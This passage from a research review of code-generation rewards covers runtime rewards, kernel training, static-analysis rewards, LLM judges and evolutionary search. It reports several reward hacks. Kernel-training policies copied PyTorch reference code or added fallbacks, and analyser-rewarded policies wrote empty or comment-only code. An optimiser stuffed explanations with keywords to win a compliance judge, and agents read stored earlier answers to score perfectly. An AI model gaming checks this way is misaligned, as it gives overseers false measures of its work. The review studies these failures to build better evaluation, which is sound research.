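*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward that counts speed only if the program is correct. Each task comes with a slow baseline program and a fast reference program written by an expert. A correct program's score starts as the fraction of the gap between these two runtimes that it closes, from 0 to 1. It earns a further 0.16 if it beats the baseline and a further 0.10 if it at least matches the expert's program. Every correct program earns at least 0.15.

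The reward for a failed program depends on how far it got: −0.05 if the response contains no usable code, 0 if the code doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes, and 0.10 if it runs but gives the wrong output. No failed program gets a higher reward than a correct one.

Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2. The policy writes four programs, and GRPO turns their rewards into advantages.

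| Program | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, 2 seconds | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| B | Correct, 4 seconds | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| C | Correct, 12 seconds | 0.15 | −0.92 |
| D | Wrong output | 0.10 | −1.02 |

The gate puts C, the slow correct program, only slightly above D, the wrong one, so training discourages both almost equally in this group. If the other three programs had all given wrong outputs, C would have had an advantage of 1.73. Training therefore encourages the same program while the policy is weak and discourages it once the policy can write faster ones.

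Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six languages, including code for graphics processors, and tested it on 306 tasks from other families. The table gives the results for three rewards. All columns except the last are shares of the 306 tasks.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | Matches or beats expert | Share of correct programs no faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
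| None (before training) | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 26.5% |
| Tests only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 36.6% |
| Runtime only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% | 16.4% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 15.0% |

When rewarded only for passing tests, the policy learned to write working programs, but more than a third of them were no faster than the slow baseline. Rewarding runtime alone made the working programs faster, but there were fewer of them.

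Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences are uncertain. Removing any one of the three small extras, including the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert, lowered the share of correct programs to about 40%. The extras themselves are unlikely to explain this drop, since the tests-only run had none of them and still reached 50%. The last column is more convincing because all six runs with a speed reward left 15% to 22% of correct programs no faster than the baseline, compared with 36.6% for tests alone.

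On another benchmark, the model's programs became only 3.9% faster on average, measured on problems it could solve both before and after training.

The expert programs aren't essential. In one of the six runs, Jing and colleagues replaced them as targets with correct solutions by GPT-5.4, and 42.8% of the policy's programs still beat the baseline. A timer still measured the policy's code, so an overrated target could not make a slow program look fast.

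### How policies cheat a timer

Models can still hack the reward when tests and a timer replace a learned judge. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels, small programs that run heavy calculations on a graphics processor. For each task, the model received a working program built on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and had to write a faster kernel to replace its operations. A correct kernel earned a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, and an incorrect one earned 0.

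The models found several ways to earn this reward without writing the kernel:

- They copied the PyTorch program. The copy is correct and runs at the original speed, so it earns 1.3.
- They wrote a faulty kernel with a fallback that called PyTorch whenever the kernel failed.
- They defined their answer as an empty extension of the reference program, so that it inherited working code.
- On tasks with several operations, they rewrote the trivial ones and left the expensive one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch.

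These programs all pass a correctness gate because their outputs are correct, and their measured times are accurate, but they don't do what the task asked for.

The benchmark also had a bug that could let wrong outputs pass. The evaluation ran the reference program first, and the new kernel could then receive the same memory with the right answer still in it, so a kernel that computed only part of the result could pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first.

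They dealt with the other hacks by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations, caught errors with a fallback, or contained `pass`, Python's keyword for an empty block. These rules apply to the program's text, which the tests and timer don't check, but they can also penalise legitimate programs that contain an empty block. A judge that reads code might recognise a copied reference program without a list of forbidden words, but the policy would then have the judge's mistakes to exploit.

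Hacking was most common with a small 7-billion-parameter model that could rarely write a correct kernel. This is partly because GRPO gives a single cheating attempt the largest possible advantage when the rest of its group gets no reward. Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to the more capable QwQ-32B, which produced legitimate solutions for training to reinforce, though it also needed the stricter rules.

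With those protections in place, they tested the trained model on 100 new tasks, giving it 16 attempts at each with eight rounds of revision. The share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. The best kernel for each task averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, up from 0.53, counting unsolved tasks as 0. The evaluation applied the same checks for cheating, so the known hacks don't explain the improvement.

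When Baronio and colleagues also gave partial credit to kernels that compiled or ran, the model wrote kernels that compiled but weren't correct. Jing and colleagues gave partial credit too, but didn't see this problem. Their partial rewards rise in small steps and always stay below the reward for a correct program, but under GRPO this doesn't prevent the problem in groups where every attempt fails. The results may differ because the policies succeeded at different rates, which neither experiment tests.

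### Static analysis as a stand-in for readability

A static analyser is the nearest equivalent to a timer for measuring readability. It can count unused variables, deeply nested branches or missing type information, and it gives the same result every time. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews several training methods that use such counts. One of them, REAL, trains a policy for correctness, security and maintainability together. Its maintainability signal comes from MyPy, which checks whether a Python program uses data types consistently.

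When REAL rewarded quality alone, the policy learned to write empty code or only comments, because an analyser finds no faults in an empty program. Broader measures have the same weakness. Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a standard formula based on length, branching and vocabulary. Checking that the code parses would not help, because a file of comments also parses.

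REAL avoids this collapse by also requiring the program to pass tests. But tests don't guarantee readable code, since a program could pass them by listing the expected answer for each test input, which no maintainer would want. REAL also evaluates its policies with the same kind of detectors that supplied the reward. Its results therefore show that the policy satisfies those detectors, but not whether a person would find the code easier to read or change.

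The same problem arises outside training. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the checks of CodeQL, a widely used analyser.

### Checking an analyser reward with other instruments

Kadam set out to find how often researchers make independent checks. The review covers 628 studies from July 2021 to October 2026, each testing a way to improve the readability, speed or security of model-written code. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the search results and extracted most of the data, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A second person, who didn't know the model's decisions, agreed with them on 91% of a sample of titles and abstracts and on 80% of a sample of full papers.

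Speed was a target in 335 of the studies and readability or maintainability in 130. Apart from correctness, only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality they weren't trying to improve. A policy trained for speed may therefore have started writing less readable code without anyone noticing.

Kadam also trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed the tests and in which the analysers found no problems. Kadam then checked the results with measures that were not part of the reward, including control-flow complexity, judgements by two language models, and human ratings. The table compares each trained model with its original version. Each version wrote four programs per task, and the same procedure chose one of the four using public tests and analyser findings.

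| Measure | Gemma 4 31B, original | Gemma 4 31B, trained | Gemma 4 26B, original | Gemma 4 26B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.23 | 12.93 | 20.65 | 13.96 |
| Complexity per function (lower is better) | 8.86 | 8.39 | 9.91 | 9.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, 1 to 5 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| Correct on recent contest problems | 29.1% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.8% |

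The analysers reported about a third fewer issues for both models. The other measures changed much less. The differences in complexity and correctness were within the margin of error, and the judge's score rose clearly only for the smaller model.

Two people rated samples of the code for readability and maintainability on a five-point scale, without knowing which method had produced each sample. Their average rating was 0.07 points higher for the trained models, with a margin of error of 0.26. An improvement of up to about a third of a point is therefore possible, but the ratings show no improvement comparable to the large drop in analyser issues.

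Kadam also trained the two models with DPO on constructed pairs of programs. Both programs in a pair passed the tests, and the preferred one had fewer analyser findings. Issues fell again, to 15.08 and 16.68 per 1,000 lines, but human ratings rose by only 0.02 points and Claude's score for the smaller model fell slightly. The labels are precise and easy to produce, but the policies mostly learned to satisfy the analyser.

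### Learned judges of readability as rewards

A learned judge might do better, since it could consider names, structure and explanations that an analyser can't assess. But Kadam lists learned reward models among the least studied training signals for every quality, including readability. Researchers who have used a model's opinion don't always check the results independently. In CodeUltraFeedback, for example, the same GPT-3.5 judge labelled the training data and scored the results.

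The evidence is mixed on whether judges agree with people about readability. On one benchmark that Kadam cites, a prompted judge's readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In Kadam's own experiment, however, Claude Opus 5.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average of the two raters' scores. A strong current model can apparently recognise much of what these raters valued.

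That correlation covers outputs from four models of very different ability and from many methods, so some of the differences between outputs were large. Agreement is probably lower when the judge compares several attempts by one policy at the same task. Also, nobody had optimised this code against the judge.

One likely way for a policy to exploit such a reward is to write longer programs. Kadam cites research on general instructions in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains from training on human preferences, and found no code study that controls for this effect. A readability judge could have the same bias if the better programs in its training pairs tended to be longer or have more comments. Tests would not catch this padding, because extra comments and needless helper functions don't stop a program from working.

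## Selection experiments with best-of-n and evolutionary search

When a judge only chooses among programs that a fixed model has written, the model can't learn to tailor its programs to the judge. But selection still favours programs that the judge overrates, and in an evolutionary search those programs become the starting point for new ones.

### Pair accuracy and finding a correct program

Paul and colleagues tested selection by having judges rank 40 solutions to each contest problem in C++, Java and Python. A mix of open models wrote the solutions, and tests showed which were correct. The table gives two measures for Python. Hits@10 is normally the share of problems for which the judge's top ten includes a fully correct program. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of all 40 programs matches their ranking by test results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means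 no relation.

| Judge | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Hits@10 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron, 70B | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.30 |
| Athene, 70B | 87.7% | 29.3% | 0.13 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4% | 96.4% | 0.44 |
| Skywork, 8B | 87.3% | 91.4% | 0.39 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 86.0% | 45.8% | 0.16 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 82.5% | 35.5% | −0.01 |
| Paul and colleagues, 0.6B | 77.0% | 86.8% | 0.22 |

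The first five judges are within three points of each other in pairwise accuracy, but their Hits@10 ranges from 29% to 96%. The smallest judge is wrong on almost a quarter of pairs, yet its Hits@10 is far higher than that of Athene, a model over a hundred times its size.

Athene's result is no better than chance. Ten programs picked at random from the 40 will include a correct one 25% of the time if only one is correct, and 70% of the time if four are. For the same reason, the high scores are less impressive than they look. Best-of-n selection also needs a correct program to be ranked first, not just in the top ten.

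The mismatch may arise because most of the correctness pairs contain two versions of the same program, before and after a fix or with and without an inserted bug. The two versions share a style, so a judge with strong stylistic preferences can still compare them well. The 40 solutions come from several models and differ in style as well as correctness, so the same preferences could easily affect the ranking more than correctness does.

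Paul and colleagues cite evidence that a judge's re-ranking performance predicts how useful it will be for training. But in Zhu and colleagues' runs, Skywork produced a worse policy than AceCodeRM, even though Skywork ranks programs far better here.

### Approval rises faster than the pass rate

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how a judge's approval changes as the number of candidates grows. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent contest problems. The same model, prompted as a judge, read each program and accepted or rejected it. Zhou then selected an accepted program at random, if there was one, and used hidden unit tests to measure the true score.

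With a single candidate, the judge approved about 47% of programs and 27% passed the tests, a gap of 0.20. With 16 candidates, the judge approved the selected program on about 88% of problems, but only 29% of the selected programs passed. The gap grew to 0.588 (95% confidence interval 0.506 to 0.669).

Much of this growth probably comes from problems on which every candidate was wrong. In a separate check of single programs, the judge accepted about 45% of the wrong ones. If these errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 16 wrong programs more than 99.9% of the time. When all 16 candidates are wrong, no judge can pick a correct one, but a good judge would reject them all.

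The nearly flat pass rate is the more worrying result. The judge seemed able to tell correct programs from incorrect ones in the single-program check, where it also accepted about 88% of correct programs. But it could get such figures by accepting most programs for easy problems and fewer for hard ones, which would not help with selection because all the candidates attempt the same problem.

The same problem appeared when other judges scored the same 1,920 programs. The gap at 16 candidates was 0.378 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.522 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap depended almost entirely on the prompt. It was 0.722 with a lenient instruction and −0.106 with a strict one, where the judge approved fewer selected programs than actually passed.

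Requiring three judges to agree doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou combined two Qwen judges with one Gemma judge, and they unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. At that rate, the panel would accept at least one of 16 wrong programs about 94% of the time, assuming its errors on different programs are independent.

Unlike a pairwise judge, an accept-or-reject judge also can't rank the programs it accepts. Singh and colleagues describe a problem with 16 candidates, only one of which was correct. With separate scoring, the correct program got 8 out of 10 and a wrong one got 10, but the correct program ranked first in direct comparisons. They also found cases where separate scoring led to the correct choice and direct comparison didn't.

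*ExPairT-LLM* (2025) argues that comparing whole programs is still too hard for language models, so it asks them narrower questions. It first groups programs that behave alike, then runs a tournament between the groups to decide which behaviour is correct. Its success rate was 13.0% higher than that of the best earlier selection method in the comparison.

### Making the judge solve the task first

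Zhou attributes the inflated approval to anchoring, in which a judge that has seen a candidate tends to find reasons to accept it. In his remedy, commit-first judging, the judge writes its own answer before comparing it with the candidate.

On school mathematics, a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the candidate. Zhou tested this with wrong answers from a policy trained to satisfy the judge. A 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the solution while assessing the candidate, but only 1.2% when it had to commit first. The judge then accepts only an exact match with its own answer, so a wrong answer gets through only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. It solved 93% of the problems, which limits false acceptances to about 7% if its answer really is independent of the candidate.

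That guarantee doesn't carry over to code, because two correct programs may share almost no lines. Zhou had the judge sketch an algorithm before comparing programs. In a control experiment, the judge wrote a complete program first instead. The table shows the gap between the judge's approval and passed tests with 16 candidates.

| Judge | Reads the candidate directly | Sketches an algorithm first | Writes a program first |
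|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3, 4B | – | 0.308 | – |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3, 14B | – | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Committing first helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but made the smallest one worse, since most of its own solutions were wrong. Even for the larger judges, a gap of about 0.2 remained. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the judge chose better programs, because the gap would also shrink if the judge rejected more programs.

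In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the remedy in a search that optimises code over twelve rounds. In each round, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs, and the best two seeded the next round. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which acted as a judge through a popular evaluation tool. A separate set of hidden tests measured correctness.

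One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The winning program also merged intervals that don't touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). No visible test covered this case. The judge correctly described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates scored at least 0.8 while failing the hidden tests. With commit-first judging, none did in either run.

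On a second task, parsing durations such as "2h30m", commit-first judging increased the number of wrong programs with high scores from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own parser accepted malformed input and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the final programs also passed exactly two-thirds, although their score from the search was 0.99. The other run recovered almost completely. Gozel concludes that commit-first judging replaces one anchor with another, so the search can converge on the judge's own mistake.

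The remaining two tasks were too easy for a gap to appear under either method, so the comparison rests on two small tasks with two runs each. Still, the duration result and the result for Zhou's smallest judge are in the same direction.

Gozel suggests quickly checking the judge before relying on the method, by having it attempt the task a few times and testing its solutions. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and even without committing first it gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. A judge's competence evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

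But the check is less conclusive for Opus than Gozel suggests. The judge writes its own solution once, before the search begins. If it really solves the interval task only a third of the time, it would start with a correct solution in both runs only one time in nine. The perfect result may be partly luck, but three attempts are too few to tell.

### Evolutionary search, step by step

Gozel's search already goes beyond best-of-n, because good candidates shape later ones. A full evolutionary search repeats the following cycle, often hundreds of times:

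1. The search picks a parent from a pool of earlier programs, usually favouring those with high scores.
2. A language model writes a child by changing the parent. This step is called mutation.
3. An evaluator compares the child with the parent, normally by running both and comparing their scores.
4. If the child is better, it joins the pool and can become a parent itself.

A judge can replace the evaluator in step 3, in step 1, or in both. Suppose 10 of 100 children are better than their parent and the judge is right in 80% of comparisons. It accepts 8 of the 10 better children but also 18 of the 90 worse ones, so more than two-thirds of the accepted children are worse than their parent.

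The 18 bad children do little harm if the search picks parents by measuring the programs in the pool, because they are then unlikely to be chosen. If the search relies only on the judge, some of them will become parents, and later changes will build on them.

### A pairwise validator in place of the reward

In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both arrangements. Their validator is a prompted model that is given a parent program and its child and outputs only whether the child is better or worse. They added it to two existing systems for evolving code, ADRS and ShinkaEvolve. Qwen3-8B wrote the programs, and either Qwen3-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the validator.

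They compared five set-ups. The baseline uses the system's full evaluator and no validator. In "Marks", the validator grades each program separately. The other three all use pairwise comparison to accept children, but they pick parents without any true reward, with an evaluation on only a few small instances, or with the full evaluator. Higher scores are better on every task.

| Task and system | Validator | Baseline | Marks | Pairwise, no reward | Pairwise, cheap reward | Pairwise, full reward |
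|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, ADRS | Qwen3-8B | 1.92 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Circle packing, ADRS | Haiku 4.5 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 2.16 | 2.25 |
| Signal processing, ADRS | Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Signal processing, ADRS | Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Transaction scheduling, ADRS | Qwen3-8B | 3,937 | 3,322 | 3,663 | 3,597 | 3,922 |
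| Transaction scheduling, ADRS | Haiku 4.5 | 3,788 | 3,175 | 3,257 | 3,290 | 3,636 |
| Circle packing, ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3-8B | 1.79 | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 2.26 |
| Circle packing, ShinkaEvolve | Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 2.26 |
| Prime counting, ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3-8B | 99.70 | 99.72 | 99.75 | 99.74 | 99.78 |
| Prime counting, ShinkaEvolve | Haiku 4.5 | 99.73 | 99.76 | 99.75 | 99.77 | 99.75 |

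Pairwise comparison without any reward beats separate scores in eight of the ten rows and ties in one. It is much less clear that pairwise comparison can replace the evaluator. Without a true reward, the validator beats the baseline in four rows and trails it in six, including by 7% and 14% on transaction scheduling.

The large gains were on circle packing and came from the set-up that keeps the full evaluator and adds the validator. This set-up may well search better, but it doesn't reduce the amount of evaluation. The lightweight reward is a more interesting compromise. It beat the baseline in three of the four circle-packing rows, though on scheduling it did about as badly as no reward.

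Many of the differences are too small to interpret. The baseline doesn't use the validator, so its two scores for the same task and system should differ only by chance. They differ by 0.13 on circle packing in ADRS and by 4% on scheduling, which is as large as several of the effects in the table. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of search strategies can also change with the number of runs and iterations. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

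The circle-packing gains are well above this noise, but the comparison doesn't show that the validator's judgement produced them. Haiku, generally the stronger model, did no better than Qwen in that set-up. Rejecting some children might help a search regardless of which ones are rejected, for example by keeping the pool small. A control that rejects children at random, at the same rate, would test this.

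On tasks that evolve prompts instead of code, Liu, Wang and colleagues also use the validator to choose parents. It compares each child with its parent and three random members of the pool. The results update Elo ratings, and candidates with higher ratings are more likely to become parents. Scores ranged from 18 points lower to 10 points higher than those from the full-reward search. Although the search was reward-free, they still used labelled examples to choose which version of the prompt to report.

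### Revising the judge against known rewards

In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) first improve the judge, then use it where rewards are unavailable. Their programs control a language model that shops on a simulated website. The judge reads a record of what the program did, such as which pages it opened and what it bought, rather than the program's source code.

The judge is a program made up of prompts, code that extracts evidence from the record, and code that adjusts the score. In the first stage, a language model rewrites this program for 20 rounds to bring its scores closer to known rewards on 500 clothing purchases. In the second stage, the judge is frozen and guides 40 rounds of evolution of a shopping program on other kinds of products, such as garden tools and electronics. The judge's scores determine which version of the shopping program is kept, and its written comments go to the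 model that proposes the next changes.

The table shows the results of searches that began with a simple, unimproved shopping program. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and each figure is the average of five searches.

| Source of the scores | Reward on the search tasks | Reward on new tasks | New tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposing the changes | 0.614 | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Prompted judge with a fixed rubric | 0.697 | 0.701 | 37.2% |
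| Judge revised against known rewards | 0.780 | 0.792 | 50.6% |

In one purchase, a customer wanted an ivory and blue rug of a certain size for under $130, and the program bought one for $100 that matched except for its size. The revised judge gave the true reward of 0.833 and flagged only the size, whereas the fixed-rubric judge gave 0.32 and wrongly flagged the price.

The gain came mostly from the revised judge's search producing better programs, presumably because the judge kept better parents during the search and gave more useful comments. Better final choices explain little of the gain, since the fixed-rubric judge usually chose one of the best programs its search had produced. Perfect selection would have raised its average only from 0.697 to 0.705.

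The size of the advantage is uncertain, however. In a second series of five searches with the same tasks and search budget, Teng and colleagues measured an average of only 0.698 with a revised judge, about the same as the fixed rubric in the first series. A judge with only an improved prompt reached 0.551 in the second series, which supports revising the judge's code as well as its prompt.

The revised judge also has a weakness that a search could exploit. On purchases that earned no reward, it overestimated the score by 0.30 to 0.40 on average, compared with 0.15 for the fixed rubric. Such failures were rare in the two sets examined, at 15 and 22 out of 500 tasks, but they could become more common if a search found a way to fail while looking successful.

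Much of what the judge learned was ordinary code, and it predicted the known rewards just as accurately with its language model switched off. In a second environment, where a program pushes a block onto a target, the revised judge recovered the exact scoring formula in its first round. The programs it guided covered 77% of the target on average, compared with 62% with the fixed rubric. Each environment kept its scoring rule when the tasks changed, so *JET* doesn't show that a judge can transfer to a new definition of success.

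### Why some judges choose well

Extra candidates barely improved results with Zhou's judge, but they helped a lot with other judges. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), small trained judges chose among programs written by a 3-billion-parameter model. The chosen programs succeeded 44.3% of the time with two candidates, 49.5% with five and 52.1% with ten, compared with 37.7% for a random choice among ten. A single program from the 33-billion-parameter version of the same model succeeded about 48.7% of the time.

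One obvious difference is that Zhou's judges were only prompted, not trained. Another is how many problems had a correct candidate. *FunDM* (2026) tested selection on 100 software tasks for which at least one recorded attempt by a coding agent had succeeded. Choosing an attempt at random solves 54.9 of these tasks on average, and an 8-billion-parameter judge solved 74. A perfect selector would have solved all 100, so the judge closed about 42% of the gap between random and perfect selection.

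Besides source code, the judges in *FunDM* and *JET* received records of what an agent did and what happened in response, which can contain direct evidence of success or failure. Zhou's judges had to infer a program's behaviour from its code alone.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, train a judge called Arbiter to produce its own evidence. Arbiter can run code while it examines a program. If it rejects the program, it must usually also supply an input on which the program fails. Anyone can then check the rejection by running the program on that input.

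Deng and colleagues first rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it almost stopped running code. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so the judge could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. The researchers then gave most of the reward for a rejection only if the judge found an input that broke the program. With this change, average accuracy on a benchmark of contest programs rose from 71% before training to 87% after.

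Arbiter was better at choosing among programs than the other methods tested, and its comments helped a model revise its solutions. On the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected score of 385 with Arbiter's feedback and 335 with feedback from the official judging system, under the same limit on official submissions.

Arbiter's acceptances are still less reliable than its rejections, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a program is correct. On a set of hard contest problems where a third of the programs were correct, about 78% of the programs Arbiter accepted were correct. The rest were wrong programs for which it had found no counterexample, and a larger pool of candidates would contain more of them.

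## Reports from systems in use and a repeated evaluation

Researchers running a designed experiment mostly find the failures they set out to measure. Systems in everyday use also fail in ways nobody designed a test for, and engineers sometimes describe these failures in reports. Such reports can show that a failure happens, but not how common it is, because engineers report only what they notice, often in a single company's systems.

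### An optimiser that rewrites the judge's instructions

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running agents that improve their own prompts. One language model rewrites a prompt, an evaluation scores the results, and the system keeps the best-scoring version. Nine of the ten evaluation sets concern contracts and legal compliance. In the tenth, a prompted judge rates code repositories from 1 to 5, and the system rewrites the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings.

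The tuned judge matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 (41%) of the other 39. The reference ratings came from two sources, which may explain part of the drop. Senior engineers rated only 15 repositories, apparently the ones used for tuning, and a model adjusted to agree with the engineers rated the rest. The lower figure therefore mostly measures agreement between two models.

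The table shows six rounds of attempts to improve the judge, all measured on the full set.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Share of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting instructions) | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the ratings | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum rating for code that leaks memory | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
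| 5 | Maximum rating for a similar leak in interface code | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the rating | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric achieved nothing, but that changing the output to put the reasons first worked. The evidence that the new order helped is thin, since round 6 gained only three repositories over the starting instructions. Putting the reasons first also doesn't help in general, since the judges of Zhang and colleagues often did better with the verdict first.

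The judge's recorded mistakes on code were scores that were too high. One service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it a 4 for robustness, and the human expert gave it a 1. A library had passwords written into the code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but misjudged its effect, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

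In an early version of the system, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the evaluation program silently filled in a 3 for every quality. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore selected the placeholder as the best rubric, a mistake that only a human check caught.

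The clearest case of an optimiser exploiting a judge's preferences comes from compliance review, not code. A judge checked whether an agent's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's, and it gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those keywords. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent became no better at finding violations. No model was trained, so rewriting a prompt can be enough to exploit a judge.

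Wahi found another failure by accident. Agents with access to files found stored answers from earlier evaluations and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. The perfect score looked suspicious because one case had a faulty reference answer that an agent could not have reached by analysing the case. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases.

The current system also has mechanical checks that a language model's approval can't override. Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, its safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the mechanical checks and a model's review but lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi warns that the failures did not come from a systematic search, so their relative frequencies mean little.

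### A repeated evaluation in which most of the code was broken

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of three models on 421 short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The models were the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and two checkpoints (saved versions) of it after GRPO training, one with tests as the reward and one with a strong judge. The first evaluation used 32 answers per problem. For the second, Fetanat generated 128 new answers per problem from the released model files, on different hardware.

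A prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the answers. It received the problem, a reference solution and the answer, and output only 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Pass@32 here is the estimated chance that the judge approves at least one of 32 answers to a problem.

| Measure | Base model | Trained with tests | Trained with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Python, first run | 0.39% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
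| Invalid Python, second run | 0.40% | 63.04% | 66.90% |
| Judge's Pass@32, first run | 95.96% | 95.72% | 96.67% |
| Judge's Pass@32, second run | 96.10% | 92.70% | 93.95% |

Two-thirds of the judge-trained checkpoint's answers could no longer run, yet its score fell by less than three points. Nearly all the invalid answers had a closing bracket of the wrong type or an extra one, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The judge approved 61% of this checkpoint's invalid answers and 83% of its valid ones. It therefore penalised the errors to some extent, but more than half of its approvals went to code that could not run.

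Pass@k does not show this damage because a single approved answer is enough for success. Suppose the judge approves 90% of one model's answers to a problem and only 10% of another's. The difference is obvious with one attempt each, but with 32 attempts the second model has a 97% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9³²), and the first is almost certain to get one.

The same thing happened in the second run. With the syntax check in the table, an answer counts only if the judge approves it and Python can parse it.

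| Scored by | Base model, Pass@1 | Judge-trained, Pass@1 | Base model, Pass@128 | Judge-trained, Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 84.12% | 68.10% | 97.15% | 96.44% |
| Judge and syntax check | 83.92% | 27.59% | 97.15% | 66.51% |
| Tests | 33.74% | 11.42% | 44.18% | 28.27% |

The gap between the two models shrinks from 16 points with one attempt to less than a point with 128 when measured by the judge's verdicts, but only from 22 points to 16 when measured by the tests. Adding the syntax check lowers the judge-trained checkpoint's Pass@128 by 30 points, so on 30% of the problems, every answer the judge approved failed that check.

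The 28.27% from the tests understates how many problems the checkpoint solved. MBPP's tests call each function by a specific name that the prompts didn't give, so correct functions with other names failed. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers from the base model, the model's Pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. That would raise its result on all 421 problems from 44% to about 85%. Most of the apparent disagreement between the judge and the tests on the base model therefore probably comes from the missing names. The syntax check doesn't depend on function names, so its result is better evidence against the judge.

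Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that parse next to every judge-based score. The check takes little compute and needs neither tests nor a safe environment for running code. In Fetanat's study, any threshold between 1% and 50% invalid answers would have separated the healthy outputs from the damaged ones. Zhu and colleagues build a similar check into CodeScaler's reward. But a syntax check would miss damage that leaves the code syntactically valid.

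A controlled experiment supports the finding without relying on the damaged checkpoints. Fetanat added one extra bracket to some of the base model's original answers and had the judge score them again. With about 60% of the answers broken, the judge's Pass@32 fell only from 96.20% to 95.96%. With practically all of them broken, it was still 91.92%, although the true score was zero. Pass@1 was more sensitive to the errors, falling from 84.0% to 69.2% with about 60% of the answers broken.

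A weaker judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was more sensitive to the damage. It approved only 30% of the judge-trained checkpoint's invalid answers, and Pass@32 under this judge fell by about 16 points between the two runs. Both judges belong to the same older model family and gave their verdicts without reasoning. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to those of newer judges or judges trained on code, but Pass@k would hide damage with any judge that approves some invalid answers.

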